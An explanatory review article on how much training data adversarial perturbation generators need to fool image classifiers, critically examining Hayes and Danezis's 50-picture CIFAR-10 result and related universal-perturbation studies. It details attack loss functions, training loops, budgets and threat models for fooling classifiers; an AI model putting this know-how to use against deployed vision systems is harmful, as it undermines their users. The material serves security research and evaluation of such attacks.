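# How much training data an adversarial perturbation generator needs for black-box attacks

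## Perturbations, generators and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make it give the wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Since 2017, several groups have trained a second neural network, a perturbation generator, to produce them. Training a generator requires example pictures, and an attacker may not have many. Suppose an attacker has 50 labelled pictures, five for each of a classifier's ten labels, while the classifier's makers trained it on 50,000. Can the attacker train a generator that makes the classifier mislabel pictures?

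The numbers match CIFAR-10, one of two picture collections used in much of this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and they do not overlap. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, trained a generator on 50 pictures, equal to 0.1% of the training set.

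The other collection, ImageNet, is far larger. Its most used part has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. A 0.1% sample of that training set would be about 1,281 pictures, little more than one per class, and a sample of 50 pictures would leave at least 950 classes with no examples. So "a small share of the data" can mean quite different things on the two collections.

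### Budgets, targets and ways of counting success

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a picture x, which is a list of pixel values, so the classifier receives x + δ. An attacker free to change anything could substitute a different picture, so experimenters require the size of δ to stay within a fixed perturbation budget ε. The two usual measures of size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in some of the pixels.

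Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used budgets of 10 in L-infinity, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 2,000 in L2. The average ImageNet picture has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so each budget is roughly 4% of the picture's norm. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, adopted the same two values and found that the choice of norm affects how the perturbation looks. Under the L2 limit, their generator concentrated part of the change in a bird-like shape in one corner, whereas under the L-infinity limit it spread the change over the whole picture to use the full allowance at each pixel. More recent work often allows larger changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred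 attacks, use an L-infinity limit of 16 on the same scale and describe it as common practice. A success rate measured at 16 is a poor guide to how well the same attack would work at 10.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, for instance "soccer ball" for every picture.

Most early attacks computed a new δ for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the idea, require that its norm stay within the budget and that adding it to a random natural picture change the label with at least a chosen probability. They went through 10,000 ImageNet training pictures one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a picture's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then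 cut the sum back to the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 10, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the validation pictures across six classifiers. None of those pictures had been used to compute the perturbations.

Papers report success in two ways that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of perturbed pictures that the classifier labels wrongly. The fooling rate is the share whose label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Take a classifier that labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and add a perturbation to all 100:

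| Label before | Label after | Pictures | Error? | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 45 | no | no |
| right | wrong | 45 | yes | yes |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 4 | yes | no |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 4 | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | 2 | no | yes |

The error rate is 53% and the fooling rate 51%. This gap hardly matters for a strong attack, but it can be most of the result for a weak one. A perturbation of zero, for example, would score an error rate of 10% on this classifier and a fooling rate of 0%. Readers therefore need the classifier's error on clean pictures to interpret an error rate. Poursaeed and colleagues give both measures for some of their attacks. Against VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, an attack with a budget of 7 changed 66.9% of the labels and left accuracy at 30.0%, an error rate of 70.0%. The two rates are equal when the classifier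 labels every clean test picture correctly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, that evaluations usually assume this.

### How a generator learns

A perturbation generator does its work in advance. The attacker trains it once, and afterwards it produces perturbations without any further optimisation. Poursaeed and colleagues set out a training loop that many later attacks share in outline:

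1. The attacker takes a classifier that already works and freezes it, so that none of its parameters can change.
2. The generator receives an input and outputs a raw perturbation of the same shape as a picture.
3. If the raw perturbation is over budget, the attacker shrinks it, multiplying it by ε divided by its norm.
4. The attacker adds the result to a training picture and clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.
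5. The frozen classifier processes the perturbed picture and outputs a probability for each class.
6. A loss function turns those probabilities into one number, which is high when the classifier is still right.
7. The attacker computes how that number would respond to small changes in the perturbed picture, follows the dependence back through the picture into the generator, and adjusts the generator's parameters to lower it.

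The loop then repeats with other pictures. Poursaeed and colleagues define the loss as the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. The cross-entropy is itself the negative logarithm of p, the probability the classifier gives to the true class. When p is 0.99, the cross-entropy is about 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. When p is 0.01, the cross-entropy is about 4.6 and the loss is about −1.5. A targeted attack uses the label the attacker wants instead of the true one, and takes the logarithm of the cross-entropy without the minus sign, so the loss falls as that label becomes more probable.

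They also tried an untargeted loss that pushes each picture towards the class the classifier ranked least likely for the clean version, and it did about as well. This loss doesn't use the true label, so an attacker who has the classifier can train on unlabelled pictures.

The generator's input at step 2 determines what kind of perturbation it produces. In their first design, Poursaeed and colleagues feed in a fixed pattern of random noise. Because the generator gets no information about the picture to be attacked, it is trained to produce a single output that works across all the training pictures, called a universal perturbation. After training, the attacker can keep this output and discard the generator. In the second design, the input is the picture itself, and each picture gets its own perturbation. The attacker then has to run the generator on every new picture, which takes 0.28 milliseconds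 per picture on the graphics card they used, compared with several minutes for a strong attack that optimises each picture separately.

At an L-infinity budget of 10, the image-fed generator changed 98.3% of labels on the classifier Inception-v3, compared with 82.7% for the noise-fed one. It was only four points ahead on VGG-19, and on VGG-16 it was behind, at 80.8% against 83.7%. The shortfall on VGG-16 must come from the training, not from any limit on what the design can express, since an image-fed generator could always learn to ignore its input and output a constant. Its advantage was much clearer in targeted attacks on Inception-v3. Averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes, the image-fed generator got the desired label on 89.1% of pictures and the noise-fed one on 52.0%.

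Generators that take an image as input are still in use. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains one against a frozen encoder, a publicly downloadable network that turns pictures into numerical features. Other people build their own classifiers on top of this encoder. The generator is trained to move each picture's features close to those of an image the attacker has chosen, and this training does not use the victim's finished classifier.

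### Four things an attacker may hold

Step 7 of the loop is the most demanding because following the loss back through the frozen classifier means computing gradients, which requires the classifier's parameters. In addition to images, the attacker therefore needs either a frozen classifier whose parameters they can read or a way to estimate the gradients without reading the parameters.

In the simplest case, the attacker can read the parameters of the target classifier, the one they want to defeat. This is white-box access, and it lets them train the generator directly against the target. An attacker without those parameters has black-box access, and what they can do depends on three other resources.

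Query access is the ability to send images to the target and see its output. Suya and colleagues describe several levels of access. The service may return a confidence score for every class, scores for the top few, or only the winning label. It may also allow no queries at all; their example is someone writing malware to get past a filter on a victim's machine, with no way to test the filter beforehand. Where queries are possible, price, rate limits or the fear of raising suspicion may keep their number down.

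A substitute classifier is one that stands in for the target and whose parameters the attacker has. The attacker computes a perturbation against the substitute and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made against one classifier to work against another. How well it transfers depends on the pair of classifiers. A universal perturbation that Poursaeed and colleagues trained against VGG-16 changed 89.6% of labels on its close relative VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152, which has a different architecture. The attacker may train a substitute or download one, and this choice greatly affects how much data the attack needs. A downloaded classifier was trained on a large collection, perhaps the same one the target learned from, so the attacker benefits from those pictures without holding any. Suya and colleagues therefore record such attackers as having no data of their own, and grade the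 quality of their data by what the downloaded classifier learned from.

An attacker's data, in the ordinary sense, can vary in at least three ways: how many pictures there are, how closely their source resembles the target's training data, and which classes they cover. Suya and colleagues treat source and classes together, as the degree of overlap with the target's data, and divide quantity by whether there is enough to train a useful model. They found few studies that vary the quantity and asked for more. Even the 50 pictures in the opening question, five from each of ten classes, reveal every category the target distinguishes. If they come from CIFAR-10 itself, they also give the attacker a sample from the same source as the target's training data.

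The term "black-box" settles only the question of parameters. Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks published under that heading and found that their assumptions about queries, data and ready-made classifiers varied widely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the word more strictly. Its black-box attacker may send queries but has no other information about how the model was trained, and one who holds data distributed like the training data counts as "gray-box". Much of the research literature ignores that line. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, apply the name "pure black-box" to an attacker who sends no queries but trains a substitute on the target's own training data, labels included. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes no queries either, but full access to one or more substitutes. At the far end, Li (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial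 Attacks against DNNs*, describes a "no-box" attacker who has a few dozen pictures from the target's domain and nothing else. None of the attackers in this table can read the target's parameters:

| Attacker | Queries | Substitute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based (Mahmood and colleagues) | yes, with scores | none | the picture to be changed |
| Adaptive (Mahmood and colleagues) | yes, labels only | trains one on the target's answers | part or all of the training data |
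| Pure black-box (Mahmood and colleagues) | none | trains one on the original labels | part or all of the training data |
| Transfer (*Defense That Attacks*) | none | already holds one or more | the pictures to be changed |
| No-box (Li) | none | trains an image-reconstruction model | tens of pictures from the same domain |

An attacker who lacks one resource can sometimes use another instead. The adaptive attacker in the table uses queries to label pictures and, if there are too few to train a substitute, can make synthetic ones and have the target label those too. For the person with 50 pictures, only the last column is filled in so far. If that person also has the target's parameters, generator training can start at once. Without parameters, queries or a ready-made classifier, the frozen model has to be trained on the same 50 pictures.

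## A generator trained on subsets of CIFAR-10

Hayes and Danezis (2017) measured how well a generator works when the attacker knows the target's parameters but has as few as 50 pictures. They first posted the paper in August 2017 as *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, with a black-box attack that sent queries to the target. They then rewrote it around a different attack and retitled it *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. The 50-picture figure comes from this version, which was mainly meant to show that a neural network can produce universal perturbations. The experiment with small training sets takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of the evaluation.

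### From random numbers to a wrong label

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a universal adversarial network. It takes in 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five layers expand these into a grid of values that grows from 3 by 3 to 33 by 33. Three more layers turn the grid into the raw perturbation δ, which consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of the three colour values at each pixel of a 32 by 32 picture. Those last three layers alone contain more than five million adjustable weights.

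The attacker then multiplies δ by a factor ω small enough to keep the result, δ′, within the budget. Poursaeed and colleagues let their generator use the whole budget from the start. Hayes and Danezis start at about a tenth of the budget and raise ω whenever the training loss stops falling. Their full budget is 4% of the image's norm, the same as that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

The attacker then adds δ′ to a training picture, clips the result and passes it to the frozen classifier, as in the loop of Poursaeed and colleagues. The attack succeeds if the classifier's most probable class differs from the one for the clean picture.

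The generator's only input is a random draw of 100 numbers, so its perturbations are universal, but each new draw gives a different one. While training a generator against VGG-19 on ImageNet, Hayes and Danezis compared perturbations from pairs of different draws using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The score never went above 0.8. They also trained generators on a single fixed draw. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet-101, the fixed version caused an error rate of 85.9% and the varying version 85.1%, so varying the draw made the attack only slightly less effective.

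### The loss

Write p₀ for the probability that the classifier gives, after the perturbation, to the label it chose for the clean picture. Write p₁ for the highest probability among all the other labels. For an untargeted attack, Hayes and Danezis train the generator to minimise

L = max(log p₀ − log p₁, −κ) + α‖δ′‖

The difference log p₀ − log p₁ measures how far ahead the original label is. If the classifier gives a perturbed picture of a ship 0.90 for "ship" and 0.05 for "airplane", the difference is about 2.89. If training changes these to 0.30 and 0.60, the difference is about −0.69, and the classifier now mislabels the picture.

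Hayes and Danezis take logarithms because most classifiers put nearly all the probability on one class. If p₀ stays near 0.9999 while a perturbation raises p₁ from 0.000001 to 0.00005, the difference between the two probabilities barely changes, but the difference between their logarithms falls by about 3.9. This gives the generator a usable signal long before any label changes.

The constant κ sets how confident the classifier must be in a wrong answer before training stops pushing a picture further toward it. It is zero in every experiment, so once the ship picture is classified as "airplane", its first term is 0 and can go no lower. The generator can then improve only by flipping pictures that are still classified correctly, which suits a universal perturbation.

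The last term penalises large perturbations, with α set to 4.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.04 limits this term to at most 0.16, which is small compared with the 2.89 for the unflipped ship. Poursaeed and colleagues have no such term and limit perturbations only by scaling them. For a targeted attack, Hayes and Danezis reverse the first term so that it measures how far the chosen label is behind the strongest other label.

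The untargeted loss works on unlabelled images because the classifier's prediction on the clean image replaces the true label. One of the losses that Poursaeed and colleagues tried also works without labels.

### Results with the full training set and with part of it

Hayes and Danezis first trained generators on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. They compared them with the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and with a data-free attack by Mopuri and colleagues, which uses the classifier's parameters but no pictures. These are the error rates on the 10,000 held-out pictures, with the L-infinity budget:

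| Classifier | Clean pictures | Generator | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Mopuri and colleagues (no pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 66.6% | 57.2% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 6.3% | 85.1% | 76.0% | 36.5% |
| DenseNet | 5.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 34.1% |

Hayes and Danezis claim in their preprint that their generator consistently beats both rival methods. In the version published at the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops (2018), they reduced the claim against Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to ten of twelve comparisons. Going by the preprint's numbers, which also cover the L2 budget and three ImageNet classifiers, the generator wins ten comparisons on the pictures it was trained on. On held-out pictures it wins eight, because the older method wins four of the six L2 comparisons. The generator wins every comparison under the L-infinity budget, which Hayes and Danezis also used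 for the subset experiment.

For that experiment they kept ResNet-101 as the target and trained the generator on smaller parts of the training set. Their text gives the result for two sizes. The last two columns here subtract the classifier's clean error of 6.25% and express what remains as a share of the full-data effect:

| Training pictures | Share of the set | Error rate | Points above clean error | Share of the full effect |
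|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5 per class) | 0.1% | 17.1% | 10.9 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 80.2% | 74.0 | 94% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 78.9 | 100% |

Hayes and Danezis conclude from this that there is "no significant difference in error rates" between a generator trained on many samples and one trained on few, and that "all that must be known is the structure of the dataset" used to train the target. The published version keeps both statements and both subset figures unchanged.

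The first statement doesn't fit the figures, because going from 50 training images to the full set raises the error rate by 68 points. With 10,000 test images, random variation in which images were drawn accounts for about half a point of the difference between two such rates.

Hayes and Danezis may have had the 10,000-picture result in mind when they wrote "few". The claim is much closer to the truth there, since the shortfall is only 4.9 points. That is still more than the 0.8-point gap between the fixed-draw and varying-draw generators, which gives a rough idea of how much two full-data runs differ. But 10,000 pictures means 1,000 per class, and an attacker with that many is hardly short of data. Just before the conclusion, Hayes and Danezis give the 80.2% figure for 20% of the training set, then add that there is virtually no difference between training on 80% of it and on 100%. A result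 at 20% can't establish that, and perhaps they meant to compare 20% with 100%.

### What 50 pictures achieved

The paper describes the 17.1% as nearly a fifth of the images. ResNet-101 mislabels 625 of the 10,000 test images without an attack and 1,710 with the perturbation. The net increase is 1,085, or about a ninth of the images.

This assumes that 17.1% is an error rate over all the test pictures, but the wording is somewhat unclear. Hayes and Danezis say they report error rates throughout the evaluation, but in this passage they write that the perturbation "fools" 17.1% of the pictures. Their released program, *Code for Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, also has an option whose name suggests that it restricts the attack to pictures the classifier gets right. If they used that option when measuring the result, there would be no clean error to subtract,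 and the attack would account for the whole 17.1%.

The way Hayes and Danezis report results elsewhere supports the first reading. In an earlier version of the paper, they attacked a model on Amazon's prediction service that had 91.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 61.3% on altered ones. They reported that the attack fooled the model with probability 38.7%, which is 100% minus 61.3%, so they counted the model's ordinary mistakes as successes. The slides for their talk also give accuracy before and after the attack.

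On either reading, Mopuri and colleagues' attack, which uses no pictures, did better. It reached 36.5% against the same classifier under the same budget, more than twice the rate of the generator with 50 pictures. An attacker with ResNet-101's parameters and those 50 pictures would have done better to run the data-free attack. Hayes and Danezis also do not compare the generator with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the 1,085 extra errors such noise would have caused.

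Their account of targeted attacks suggests which pictures the generator flipped. For all three CIFAR-10 classifiers, they found some pictures on which the right label was only slightly more probable than the attacker's chosen one, and others on which it was a thousand to ten thousand times as probable. Early in training, the generator finds perturbations that flip the pictures with small gaps, but it needs much longer to flip the majority. A generator that flips about one picture in nine may not have progressed beyond those with small gaps.

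So the 50-picture generator may have had too little training as well as too little data. The paper lists only one set of training settings for CIFAR-10, with 500 passes through the training pictures, batches of 128 and one adjustment of the generator per batch. A full training set makes 391 batches, so 500 passes give about 195,000 adjustments. Fifty pictures fit in one batch, so 500 passes give only 500 adjustments. The gradual scaling could make the shortage worse, because the perturbation starts at a tenth of the budget and grows only when the loss levels off. If these settings applied to every subset, the generators trained on small subsets had both less data and fewer adjustments, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Batch sizes from 16 to 128 made no notable difference to the error rate on CIFAR-10, but even batches of 16 would give the 50-picture generator only 2,000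 adjustments.

Hayes and Danezis report the error rate only on held-out pictures for this experiment. The rate on the 50 training pictures would resolve much of the uncertainty about the result. If it were around 85%, the generator would have found a perturbation that works on those pictures but not on others, as expected with too little data. A rate around 17% would mean that the generator had failed even on its training pictures, and that longer training might have helped. With the full training set, the error rates are close, at 83.2% on training pictures and 85.1% on held-out ones, so overfitting was not a problem at that size.

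The result also looks stronger because the target was ResNet-101, the easiest of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers to fool. Against VGG-19, a generator trained on the full training set produced an error rate of only 66.6%. The paper gives no subset figures for VGG-19 or DenseNet.

### Whether the structure of the dataset is enough

The claim about structure is harder to judge, partly because the paper doesn't define the word. In the earlier version, Hayes and Danezis found that an attacker with 600 pictures did about as well as one with 60,000, the size of the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added that an attacker would need at least one picture from each class, and realistically more, to learn something about the structure of each class. So "structure" seems to mean roughly what the classes are and what their members look like. Hayes and Danezis said they had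 not tried to work out how much an attacker needs to know about the dataset, and left the question to future work.

The similarity between 600 and 60,000 examples came from a different attack. The generator in that version took in a picture and returned an altered one, and its loss weighed misclassification against visual similarity. In the paper's comparison on MNIST, its largest pixel change averaged between 1.23 and 2.39, depending on the weighting, while a substitute-based attack used 0.3. A generator that can change pictures this much has an easier task, so it may well need fewer examples. The 17.1% is evidence that the finding did not carry over to universal perturbations under a 4% budget, although the conclusion of the rewritten paper reads as though it had.

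Hayes and Danezis varied the number of pictures but kept all ten classes in the 50-picture set, so they did not test whether structure is what counts. That test would require removing the structure, for instance by training on 50 pictures from only two classes. Their generator reached 17.1% with five examples of every class and access to the classifier's parameters, so knowing the classes was not enough for a strong attack in this set-up. Mopuri and colleagues' attack was moderately successful, at 36.5%, without using pictures of any class.

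The paper cites *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) and says the two findings agree on the number of source images an attack needs, but the two numbers measure different things. Papernot and colleagues began with 100 or 150 pictures of digits as seeds for training a substitute classifier. They had the target label the seeds and synthetic variations of them, which turned 100 seeds into 6,400 labelled examples. They then computed a separate perturbation for each picture they attacked, without a generator. Their result shows that a few seeds can be enough when the attacker can query the target thousands of times, but not how many pictures a generator needs to find one perturbation to use on every picture.

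### The classifier behind the 50 pictures

Hayes and Danezis state that the attacker in the subset experiment has white-box access, because they pass the target's error back into the generator, whereas Papernot and colleagues' attacker could not read the target's parameters. The experiment therefore measures a white-box attack with few pictures. It would be evidence about black-box attacks only if a perturbation from the generator trained on 50 pictures also fooled another classifier, but the paper's transfer tests all use generators trained on the full set.

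The August 2017 version was about black-box attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which sorts attacks by the information they need, lists Hayes and Danezis (2017) among those that use only the target's output scores. The rewritten paper replaced that version under the same preprint number, so a reader who looks up the old citation now finds a white-box attack.

The phrase "0.1% of the training set" also understates the data behind the attack, because the attacker uses the parameters of ResNet-101, which was trained on all 50,000 images. The attacker therefore benefits from images they do not hold, as does someone who downloads a substitute model.

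### ImageNet classifiers and pictures they had not seen

When they describe their assumptions, Hayes and Danezis say that they take the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker has the target's own training pictures. Their ImageNet experiments don't work that way. They took the 50,000 validation pictures, used 40,000 of them (40 per class) to train the generators, and kept 10,000 (10 per class) for testing. The targets were ready-made classifiers that anyone can download. Standard models of this kind learn from ImageNet's training set, and their makers keep the validation pictures aside to measure accuracy. So the generators probably trained without a single picture that the targets had learned from. These are the error rates on the 10,000 test pictures, again with the L-infinity budget:

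| Classifier | Clean pictures | Generator | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Mopuri and colleagues (no pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.0% | 84.6% | 82.3% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.6% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 36.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 73.8% | 33.7% |

These classifiers make far more mistakes on clean pictures than the CIFAR-10 ones, so the raw rates exaggerate the attack's effect. After subtracting clean error, the generator raises the error rate by about 56 percentage points on VGG-19, 67 on ResNet-152 and 54 on Inception-v3. The attack is still strong, and it is better evidence than the subset experiment that an attacker doesn't need the target's training data. The 40,000 pictures are equal in number to about 3% of the training set, and if the classifiers were standard ones, none of the pictures are in it.

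The validation pictures still gave the attacker a good deal of help, because they come from the same source as the training pictures and cover all 1,000 classes equally. Forty pictures per class is also eight times as many as in the smallest CIFAR-10 subset, and Hayes and Danezis did not repeat the ImageNet experiment with fewer. In a caption in the published version, they write that they make no assumption about the distribution of the training set. This is true of the method, because the loss does not require pictures from a particular source, but they trained every generator in the paper on the same kind of pictures as the target.

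Three groups posted universal-perturbation generators within days of each other in December 2017, and Hayes and Danezis compare theirs with the other two on ImageNet. Against VGG-19, they list scores of 84.6% for their own generator, 80.1% for Poursaeed and colleagues, and 83.8% for a second, generator-based method by Mopuri and colleagues. Against Inception-v1, Mopuri and colleagues lead with 90.4%, followed by Hayes and Danezis with 80.9% and Poursaeed and colleagues with 79.2%. Hayes and Danezis copied the other groups' numbers from their preprints. Poursaeed and colleagues measured the share of labels that changed, so the two-to-five-point leads Hayes and Danezis have over them may come partly from a difference in metrics.

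The targeted attacks on ImageNet hint at where a generator's information about the classes comes from. Hayes and Danezis picked three target labels at random: golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. The perturbation for "golf ball" succeeded on 65.4% of pictures against Inception-v3, 73.4% against ResNet-152 and 51.4% against VGG-19. "Stone wall" was the hardest of the three, at 44.7% on VGG-19. They noticed that the perturbations looked like their target class, and that those for "golf ball" plainly showed a golf-ball pattern.

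The dimples almost certainly came from the classifier's weights. The generator takes only random numbers as input, so it never received a picture of a golf ball. The 40 golf-ball pictures in the training set could not have taught it much either, because a picture that the classifier already labels "golf ball" meets the attacker's goal and, with κ at zero, adds nothing to the first term of the loss.

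If the classifier supplies so much, the training pictures may not need to show the target's classes at all. Zhang (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images*, tried this by computing targeted universal perturbations on a proxy dataset, which stood in for the target's own training data. The results were comparable to those of the best methods that used the original data, but Zhang still backpropagated the loss through the target network.

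## How success grows with the number of images when the attacker holds the classifier

Hayes and Danezis tried partial datasets on one classifier with ten labels. Other researchers have varied the number of images in white-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with widely different results. One group attacked ResNet-50 and found that 100 images worked almost as well as 20,000. Another group attacked the same network with the same budget, and the standard method changed only about a quarter of the labels with 100 images, compared with about 80% with 1,000. This gap seems to come more from how the attacker searches for the perturbation than from what the images contain.

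### Attacks that keep improving with more pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how many images their iterative method needs against GoogLeNet. With 500 images, which leave at least half of the classes without an example, the perturbation changed more than 30% of labels on the validation set, and with 10,000 it changed 78.9%. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports a rate of about 50% for 2,000 images. Each four- or fivefold increase in images therefore added roughly 20 to 30 percentage points.

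A small replication gives some idea of how well the perturbation works on new pictures. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Radji (2022) ran the iterative method on 1,000 pictures, 50 from each of 20 classes, against VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-19. The perturbation changed 56% of labels on those pictures and about 40% on the validation set. But the validation set's roughly 5,000 pictures included the 1,000 used to make the perturbation, so the rate on the other 4,000 must be about 36%. With 10,000 pictures and GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a drop of only about two points, from 80.8% on the pictures they used to 78.9% on new ones.

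Overfitting can't fully explain the result, because Radji set a target of 80% on the 1,000 pictures and the method never reached it. Radji attributes the shortfall to the small number of pictures. But a smaller set should make the target easier to reach, since a single perturbation has to work on fewer pictures. The search may have got stuck, or a classifier with only 20 labels may be harder to fool.

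Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found more direct evidence that the iterative method searches poorly. They compared it with ordinary gradient steps on the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten passes and an L-infinity budget of 10 for both. Their gradient method tries to raise the classifier's average cross-entropy over a batch. Cross-entropy on a single picture can grow without limit, so they cap each picture's loss to stop a perturbation from scoring well by making the classifier very wrong about one picture and leaving the rest alone. With the cap of 9 they used against Inception-v3, pushing the probability of a picture's right label below about 0.0001 doesn't raise the score any further.

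GoogLeNet labels 69.7% of clean validation pictures correctly. The iterative method reduced this to 40.7%, and the gradient method to 19.8%. On the training pictures, accuracy was 43.5% after the iterative method and 17.2% after the gradient method. The iterative method therefore failed on many of its own training pictures, so its slow improvement between 500 and 10,000 pictures probably understates what an attack could achieve with sets of that size.

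Shafahi and colleagues also varied the number of pictures, using Inception-v3 as the target. The attack improved sharply once the pictures outnumbered the 1,000 classes, although they show this only in a graph. The result is more informative than most because the small sets got about as much training as the larger ones. Training made 100 passes over 500 pictures, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 over anything larger, so a set of 500 and a set of 5,000 would both give 50,000 picture presentations in total. The shortage of pictures itself therefore seems to have weakened the attack here.

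It is less clear that the number of classes determines the threshold, since all the image sets came from a collection with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis's 50-image attack was weak even though they had examples of every class.

In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) measured a smoother rise. They trained a generator that turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, with ResNet-152 as the target, a budget of 10 and equal numbers of pictures from every class. The fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 pictures to 73.2% with 2,000, 78.2% with 4,000, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. The smallest run used 2,000 pictures in total, because they tested on another 1,000 to decide when to stop training. Their loss also rewards varied perturbations, which lowers the fooling rate somewhat. In a separate test on ResNet-50, cutting the weight of this reward to a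 tenth raised the fooling rate from 86.6% to 89.0%.

An attacker who can do more than add a fixed pattern can succeed with fewer images. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, trained a generator that produces both an ordinary universal perturbation and a map of pixel displacements. The map is the same for every image and slightly warps each one before the perturbation is added. A limit of 0.1 keeps the displacements of adjacent pixels within about a tenth of a pixel of each other.

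The attacks on GoogLeNet used sets of 500 to 4,000 images. With 4,000 images, the perturbation alone had a success rate of roughly 80% at a budget of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 10 out of 255). Adding warping and lowering the budget to 0.03 gave the same rate with 1,000 images and over 60% with 500. Warping with the full 0.04 budget gave more than 95% with 1,000 images.

Zhang and colleagues compare their 60% with the 30% that the iterative method achieved with 500 pictures on the same network. Warping needs fewer pictures partly because it is allowed to change pixel values more. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by a tenth of a pixel, the values along it change by 0.1, more than three times the stated L-infinity limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures exceed this limit, and argue that people notice warping less than added noise, which may be true.

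### Attacks that need very few pictures

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed only 16 pictures to find a perturbation that changed more than half of the labels. Their search ignores the labels and looks for the perturbation that most disturbs the output of one chosen layer of the network. For a small perturbation δ, that output changes by approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels of picture x. They choose the δ that makes J(x)δ as large as possible in total over a batch of pictures, while changing no pixel by more than 10. Storing the matrices for 64 pictures would take about 30 terabytes, so they find δ by a power method, which only needs to multiply vectors by the matrices and their transposes.

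On VGG-19, 16 images gave a fooling rate of 56% and 64 gave 60%. Changing the batch size made little difference. But the method levels off early, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images and the same budget. This is probably because the largest disturbance in one layer isn't necessarily the one that changes the most labels, and extra images can't correct for that.

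With 64 pictures, Khrulkov and Oseledets got 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. All these rates are for the best layer. The four layers listed for VGG-19 ranged from 33% to 60%. Khrulkov and Oseledets compared them on all 50,000 validation pictures, so an attacker with only 64 would have much less to go on when picking a layer. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists this method and the generator of Hayes and Danezis as techniques that need only a small share of the data. That description fits the VGG-19 results, but not the 50-picture result on CIFAR-10.

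*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) contains the strongest claim about small training sets, although it is mainly about loss functions. The study tested the same losses in two set-ups. In the direct set-up, the attacker starts from a perturbation of zero, adjusts its pixels by gradient steps and rescales it to the full budget after each step. The second set-up uses a generator that takes images as input, much like that of Poursaeed and colleagues. Both used 20,000 images, five passes through the data, batches of 20 and a perturbation budget of 10. Depending on the loss, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 ranged from 78.5% to 94.8% in the direct set-up and from 76.4% to 98.0% with the generator.

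To test the effect of data size, they used only ResNet-50 and one loss, which increases the cross-entropy with the label the classifier originally chose. With 20,000 pictures, this loss gives success rates of 91.8% in the direct set-up and 98.0% with the generator. They then cut the training set to as few as 100 pictures and found both set-ups "minimally affected". The same was true of a targeted attack, which tried to make the classifier label every picture a grey owl. They plot the rates for the smaller sets but don't give exact numbers.

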